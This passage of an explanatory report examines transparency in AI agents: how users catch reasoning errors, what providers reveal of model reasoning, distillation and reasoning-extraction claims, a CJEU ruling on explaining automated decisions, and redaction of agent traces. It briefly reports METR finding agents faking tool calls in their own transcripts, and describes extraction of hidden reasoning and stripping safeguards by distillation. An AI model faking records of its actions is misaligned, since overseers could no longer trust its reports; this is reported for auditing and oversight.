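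The kettle refund also involves an omission, a kind of error that is harder to notice. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 people to look for errors in a model's reasoning about moral situations. Participants flagged 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions. They also flagged 16% of the sound examples, so some of the omissions they caught were probably guesses. Average trust was 3.2 out of 7 for sound reasoning and 2.9 for reasoning with an omission. A confident tone made people less likely to notice errors but didn't change how much they said they trusted the system. Every participant saw some reasoning, so the study didn't test whether showing none would have been better.

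Nothing in the kettle agent's reasoning was contradictory or invented. It simply never mentioned version 4.

### Showing users what the model assumes about them

TalkTuner, the dashboard that shows a chatbot's inferences about its user, gives a very selective view of the model's internal activity. In the lab's own small user study, participants liked seeing the inferences, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a stronger sense of control.

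A reported sense of control doesn't show that people made better decisions. Users also can't tell whether the dashboard has read the model correctly, or whether the model used the trait in its answer. The sliders help with the second problem. If the customer with the refused headphones saw "low income" beside the refusal, she could move the slider, ask again several times and see whether the answer changed.

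### What people in charge of AI ask for

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists and surveyed 370 executives. The interviewees worried about employees creating thousands of agents that nobody tracks. One, who worked in healthcare, described how a person with access to patient records could build an agent and share it with a colleague without that access. The colleague could then get the records through the agent.

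Nearly all interviewees first wanted a list of the company's agents and their owners. They also asked for a card describing each agent, a map of the agents and tools it connects to, a record of its permissions at the time of each decision, and a way to stop it. They cared more about controlling what agents do than about how models reason. In the survey, 80% of executives rated automatically blocking agents that break rules as critical or highly critical, and 76% said the same of audit trails.

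Interviews are good for finding problems that a designer hadn't considered. The list of agents is an example, since a trace viewer can't help with an agent that nobody knows exists. But ten interviews can't show how common a problem is, and asking people what they want doesn't test whether it would help them. The survey has a similar weakness, because executives could call everything critical without having to pay for any of it. Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they thank the company's experts for their insights, so some of the interviewees may have been colleagues.

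*Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026), a University of California, Berkeley playbook for managers, compares transparency to the documents for a building. Occupants need exit signs, operators need blueprints and inspectors need compliance reports. It draws on a survey of 400 users, developers and policymakers. Users prioritized sources, privacy information and signs of how confident the system was, while developers and policymakers put more weight on training data and independent audits. Only 32% of users had ever opened a model card, the standard document describing a model.

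Smith and Luka, whose work Google funded, sensibly recommend keeping explanations simple, offering more detail to those who want it, and testing the explanations on the intended readers. They also list written reasoning among the signals that help users decide whether to trust an answer, but the experiments support this much less well for written reasoning than for sources. Their playbook often treats greater trust as a benefit, even though a display fails if it makes people trust wrong answers more.

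### Everything or a selection?

The best argument for showing full detail is that people who design summaries and viewers don't know what will go wrong. Husain found five nearly useless model calls by reading raw network traffic, and no library would have included them in its summary. METR found that agents had faked tool calls in their own transcripts. A viewer designed before this discovery would probably have displayed the fake calls as normal steps.

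However, most people won't read the detail. The participants who struggled with Magentic-UI's record were familiar with agents and were in a study to check the agent's work, and a customer who wants her $16 has less patience than they did.

An agent's interface can show a short summary and keep the full record underneath, much as browsers keep developer tools closed until somebody opens them. This avoids clutter, but users still have to know when to look. A broken web page usually looks broken, whereas the kettle refund came with a polite message and no error. If the summary reads only "Refund completed", users have little reason to open the full record.

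How much this matters depends on whether the fault repeats. Suppose the expired policy affects 20 customers a day, and each has a 5% chance of opening the details and spotting the problem. The chance that at least one customer spots it is 64% on the first day (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 99.9% within a week. If that customer complains and the shop acts, it can repair the fault for everyone. Full detail can therefore be worth offering even if few customers use it.

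If the fault affects only one customer, she has a 5% chance of finding it, and nobody else will. Catching such a fault therefore depends mostly on the top layer, which should state the facts most likely to expose a mistake, such as the amount withheld and the date of the rule, even if they make the message less reassuring. The shop can test different versions of this layer by giving staff a mixture of sound and faulty refunds and counting how many of each they judge correctly.

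## What is kept confidential, and how access is arranged

The full record of the kettle refund contains a customer's messages, the shop's private instructions and text from another company's model. The customer, the shop and that company each have a reason to keep part of the record from other readers.

### Four reasons to withhold

| Reason | Who it protects | Parts of the record affected |
|---|---|---|
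| Personal data | Customers, and anyone named in a document the agent reads | Prompts, tool results, replies, and reasoning that repeats them |
| Business secrets | The deployer | System prompt, tool descriptions, internal documents, order of the steps |
| Distillation, or training a rival model on this one's output | The provider | The model's original reasoning and, to a lesser extent, its answers |
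| Security | Whoever owns or relies on the systems the agent can reach | Passwords, access keys, details of safeguards |

Personal data is hard to confine to one part of the record because every model call includes the earlier conversation. If the customer mentions that she is returning the kettle because of an illness, her message will appear in five of the nine spans. The model may also mention the illness in its reasoning.

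Business secrets can leak even without content capture, because the names and order of the tool calls show how the shop handles refunds. The system prompt is more sensitive because it might contain instructions the shop doesn't want customers to see, such as offering store credit before money.

If a recorded tool call includes the payment service's access key, anyone who can open the trace may be able to move money. Revealing a rule that refunds under $50 skip the fraud check is also risky, because thieves would know to keep their claims below that amount.

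### What the main providers show

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), an article from the AI Disclosures Project, compared providers' policies in June 2025. It rated Anthropic the most open because Anthropic showed a model's full reasoning, while OpenAI gave developers only a summary, and only after a verification process.

That comparison is out of date. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning but Claude 4 models return a summary. According to Anthropic's *Thinking* and the guide to reasoning models from OpenAI, the two companies' policies were much alike by November 2026:

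| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | No display setting returns it | Not available |
| Summary | On request; newer models leave it out by default | On request; the latest models may require the customer to verify its organisation |
| Encrypted copy of the original | Comes with each block of reasoning | Comes with the reply when OpenAI isn't storing the conversation |
| Length of the original | Included in the number of tokens billed | Reported separately |

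The encrypted copy lets a model continue its earlier reasoning. The customer's software sends it back with the next message, and the provider decrypts it. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening the session logs on his own computer to read the model's reasoning. He found a 600-character signature and no text. Willison could read Claude Code's prompts because they passed through his machine, but encryption means that controlling the machine no longer gives access to the reasoning. (McCanna understood from the documentation he read in 2026 that an enterprise agreement could provide the full text, so some large customers may get more than the table shows.)

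Anthropic may also remove parts of the reasoning for safety and send them only in encrypted form. On several newer models, asking for the reasoning in the answer may lead to a refusal. Some models write progress updates between tool calls for the person watching. When a developer asks for summaries, these updates look the same as summaries of reasoning, so an investigator could mistake an update for part of the model's reasoning.

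The protections also limit how a developer can replay a run. Suppose the shop's developer wants to change one line of the system prompt, keep the recorded steps up to the policy search, and see whether the model still pays $64. OpenAI's latest models drop any reasoning that follows an edited passage, and Anthropic's may reject the request. The developer can still change the search result and rerun everything after it, because the reasoning before it remains valid.

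DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took the opposite approach in 2025 and showed all users the full reasoning of its R1 model. The AI Disclosures Project's article reports that this was hugely popular and put pressure on Western companies to do the same. People can also see the full reasoning of models they download and run themselves, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

### What a summary leaves out

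Anthropic has a second model write the summaries, and the model doing the task never receives them. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) say in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* that OpenAI's method isn't public. They found that summaries from GPT-5.4 mini had a median length of about 592 tokens, and that the original reasoning was typically about 4.2 times as long.

One example is a maths problem about vectors. The summary lists the planned steps (work out two expressions, set up a proportion, solve it) and adds that each step should be clear. It leaves out the calculation, which appears in full in the final answer, so someone checking the result would learn more from the answer than from the summary.

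An accurate summary can also leave out the detail a developer needs. In the kettle case, the original reasoning might include "Version 4 also came up, but version 3 has the higher score." The summary "Checked the returns policy and calculated the deduction" would be true, but the developer could not tell from it that the search had found the right document.

Summaries can be wrong as well as incomplete. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) cites research showing that summarising can introduce invented details. Sometimes there is no summary. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, describing the company's internal position, acknowledged that two older models, o3 and o3-pro, sometimes omitted summaries, particularly when the request included tools, as requests from agents normally do.

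An outsider can test a summary only in limited ways. The token count shows how much text is missing, and the trace may contradict a claim, for instance if the summary mentions looking up a date but the trace shows no such tool call. Neither check shows what the summary left out. According to a 2025 article by the AI Disclosures Project, no tools existed for assessing how faithful summaries were to the full text. An outsider can't build one without access to both the summaries and the full text.

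A provider could solve this by letting an auditor compare summaries with originals. If the auditor checked 300 randomly chosen pairs and found no serious omissions, the true rate of such omissions would probably be below 1%. In individual disputes, the encrypted copies might help a deployer that stores them, because the provider could decrypt the exact reasoning for a court if it still had the key. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the copies as a way to continue a conversation, not as evidence, so a deployer shouldn't count on this.

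### Does hiding the reasoning prevent distillation?

Laboratories often distill their own models into smaller versions, which Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls a legitimate use of the method. The dispute is over rivals who distill a model without permission. A model's reasoning is especially useful to them because it contains steps that the answer leaves out. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* argues that a copied model could also learn to carry out cyberattacks without the safeguards that would make the original refuse.

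The laboratories made several accusations in 2026. All the figures below are their own claims, and some come from *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Tom's Hardware) and *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (OKdiario).

| Month of claim | Company | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
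| September | Anthropic | Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 of its customers' requests in ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts |
| September | OpenAI | Over 4,000 users made 16,000 requests in a July campaign to extract hidden reasoning, with people linked to Moonshot at its core |
| November | OpenAI | It acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week |

OpenAI didn't say how many of the July attempts succeeded. Moonshot has denied building its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and China has rejected the accusations. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports later allegations and notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support them.

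Outside researchers, including some from the University of Tübingen and the security company Snyk, have confirmed that hidden reasoning was recoverable. In an August 2026 study described in The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?*, they recovered it from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models by exploiting a weakness that the companies have since patched. For some prompts, Kimi K3's output was strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation". They also warned that attackers could have used the same weakness to get passwords and access keys, so the reasoning needs protection for security reasons too.

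Preventing extraction doesn't prevent distillation. Zhang and colleagues trained models on plausible reasoning reconstructed from what GPT-5.4 mini shows its users. A small Llama model trained this way scored 52.4% on a maths test, compared with 16.4% when trained on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. The gap may overstate the benefit of the reconstructed reasoning, because training on answers can make a model worse, as it did in another of their tests, where a Qwen model's score fell from 71.2% to 61.0%. But the reconstructed reasoning was clearly more useful for training than the material OpenAI released.

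OpenAI's own study had mixed results. As OKdiario reports, OpenAI trained two copies of a model on another model's programming and defensive security work, one with the exact reasoning and the other with what users normally see, including summaries. The copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it did better only at the highest level of computing power tested, and did worse than the other copy at lower levels. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the spread of hacking ability.

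OpenAI also reports that attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a large improvement if the internal test resembles real attacks, but the test measures recovery of the exact text, which Zhang and colleagues didn't need. Rivals also have other sources. OpenAI told a US congressional committee in February 2026 that Chinese companies had "moved beyond" extracting reasoning to more complex methods, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies were buying conversation logs from legitimate accounts, so a deployer's stored traces could also be worth money.

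Hiding the reasoning therefore makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it, and it probably hurts auditors more than rivals. A rival can use any reasoning that teaches a model well, even if the original model didn't write it, but an auditor needs the original model's exact text, which reconstruction can't supply. *RECAST* (2026), which presents another reconstruction method, describes its result as a proxy for the hidden reasoning.

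Some researchers have looked for a version of the reasoning trace that people can read but rivals can't easily train on. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, remove the model's self-talk and reorder its intermediate conclusions, which they report consistently disrupted distillation. The reformulated trace keeps more information than a summary and might suit a student who wants to follow a proof. It would be a poor record for an investigator, because a remark such as "wait, is this policy still in force?" may be the best evidence of what the model detected, and when. The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* is worse for this purpose because it deliberately alters the sentences that matter most to the answer.

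### When a company claims a trade secret

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. In 2019, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken EU data protection law by neither giving her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment nor adequately justifying its refusal to do so. The authority responsible for enforcing that decision thought Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough, so CK went back to court.

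An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the woman should get the personal data used, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the company's account was accurate.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance, and the Court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which data the company used and how they affected the result. The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, so neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much different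 data would have changed the result.

A bank couldn't meet this duty by sending a rejected applicant an execution trace. It would come much closer by saying, "We refused the loan because your income varied by more than 30% from month to month. We would have approved it if the variation had been below 20%," if that were true. The right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, and a $16 shortfall on a kettle probably doesn't have such effects.

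A company that considers the information a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and may order full or partial disclosure. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The EU Court of Justice ruled that EU law doesn't allow this, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

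This arrangement is sensible because the company no longer decides for itself whether its secret outweighs the customer's right. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* expects questions about when and how companies should consult the authorities, and a heavier burden on those authorities. The case concerned a credit score. If a bank uses an agent built on a hosted model, it can hand over its prompts, rules and traces, but it doesn't have the model's original reasoning. The Court held that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining, but it didn't have to decide what happens when another company holds part of the record.

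### Ways to share part of the record

Turning off content capture keeps most secrets out of the record, but it also leaves out most of the evidence. Redpanda's *See What Your Agent Did*, the documentation for a commercial product that records agents' conversations, describes a metadata-only setting that keeps each tool call's name, status and duration but drops its arguments and result. The viewer marks these as not recorded, so a reader at least won't assume that the call had no content. The kettle refund would still look like a healthy run under this setting.

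Software can also redact personal data before storage by scanning each span and replacing names, addresses and card numbers with labels. If each of the shop's 50,000 daily runs contains one name and the software finds 99% of them, it will miss 500 names a day. Replacing every name with "[customer]" also prevents the shop from seeing that three complaints came from the same person.

A consistent code for each customer avoids that problem. The shop should make the code by hashing the customer's order number together with a secret key. Without the key, someone could work out the order number from the code. If order numbers have six digits, there are only a million possibilities, and a computer can hash them all in about a second and look for the match. The shop should store the key away from the traces, so that only a few people can connect a code to a customer.

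Short retention limits how much a thief or a curious employee can find, but faults are often discovered late. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, the evidence of the Medicare access would have disappeared before its staff documented the incident on day 54. The shop could set different limits for different fields, such as 60 days for conversations and two years for amounts, policy versions and approvals.

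Access by role lets different employees see different parts of a record. The default settings need checking, because every built-in set of permissions in Redpanda's product, even "Read only", lets its holder read transcripts. An administrator who gives a new colleague the lowest level of access may be sharing customers' conversations unintentionally.

Some material is too sensitive to send outside the company, but an outside auditor can read it on site. The auditor works on the company's computers, can't copy anything out, and agrees with the company beforehand on what the report may include. EU law on trade-secret disputes offers a model. Courts can limit who sees documents and attends hearings, and can publish a judgment with the secrets removed. At least one person from each side must still have access.

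METR's investigation at OpenAI was an arrangement of this kind and gave the researchers original reasoning that OpenAI's customers can't get. Embedded evaluators would work inside the company permanently, so they could ask for records before an incident instead of afterwards. But they would depend on the company for access and perhaps for pay. A contract could protect their independence by letting them choose which runs to examine and requiring the report to mark where anything was removed.

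The AI Disclosures Project's article proposes combining such arrangements, so that businesses that use AI in critical work would get full reasoning, safety researchers would get enough data to test their methods, and regulators would get decision processes they can audit. Giving businesses full reasoning is the hardest part to reconcile with the fear of distillation, because a rival can also become a business customer.

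### The refund run after redaction

For the kettle refund, the shop might set access like this:

| Field | Customer | Support manager | Developer | Outside auditor | Question nobody can answer if the field is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and order number | Yes | Yes | Code only | Code only | Who should receive the missing $16? |
| Customer's exact message | Yes | Yes | Names removed | In a secure setting | Did her wording affect the result? |
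| System prompt | No | No | Yes | In a secure setting | Did the shop tell the agent to deduct 20%? |
| Policy and search results | The rule applied | Version and dates | Everything | Everything | Did the search find version 4? |
| Amount refunded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Was the refund too small? |
| Payment access key | No | No | No | No | None that these readers need to ask |
| Reasoning summary | No | No | Yes | Yes | What did the provider report about the model's reasoning? |
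| Original reasoning | No | No | No | Only through the provider | Did the model write that the rule might have expired? |

The access key should never enter the record, because it is the only field the shop can leave out without losing information that somebody may need later.

If the shop's redaction software replaces the customer's whole message with "Customer requests a refund for a kettle," the shop can still find the $16 error, because the record keeps the amount, the policy version and the approval. But in the headphones case, where the shop suspected that the agent had reacted to the customer's spelling, the same redaction, though meant to protect the customer, would remove the evidence needed to check for bias. Nobody could rerun the original message with the spelling corrected.

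Removing less from a record can sometimes protect confidential information just as well. If the shop treats its internal policies as business secrets and strips the search results from the auditor's copy, the auditor will see a $64 refund but be unable to tell that it was wrong. Leaving in the words "returns-policy-v3, replaced on 1 June" would expose the fault and keep the policy's contents confidential.

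### Is confidentiality an excuse?

A company that wants to hide a mistake can call the evidence confidential, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the claim is honest. In the Austrian case, Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court, the company's information suggested that her credit was good, although the actual assessment had led to her being refused. The Court of Justice said the company would have to explain the difference. CK could see the contradiction only because she already knew the outcome.

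The providers' reasons are also hard to separate from their commercial interests. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* states that users see only summaries of the reasoning "for safety", and Anthropic writes that summaries prevent misuse. Both companies would lose money if rivals copied their models. Computer Weekly points out that laboratories complaining about theft are widely accused of training on other people's work without permission.

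Even so, some hidden reasoning is sensitive, and the August study showed that it could expose passwords. The AI Disclosures Project's article criticises the secrecy but also reports a reason for it that favours oversight: OpenAI feared that publishing the reasoning would create pressure to clean it up during training.

These are good arguments against showing everything to everybody, but much weaker ones against showing it to an auditor who is bound to secrecy and doesn't train models. A company with an honest concern can usually say which field it wants to protect, from whom, and what harm disclosure would do, and then offer that field to a court or auditor in private. If the shop refuses to give its auditor even the version number of its returns policy because its "workflow is proprietary", the auditor has good reason to think confidentiality is an excuse.
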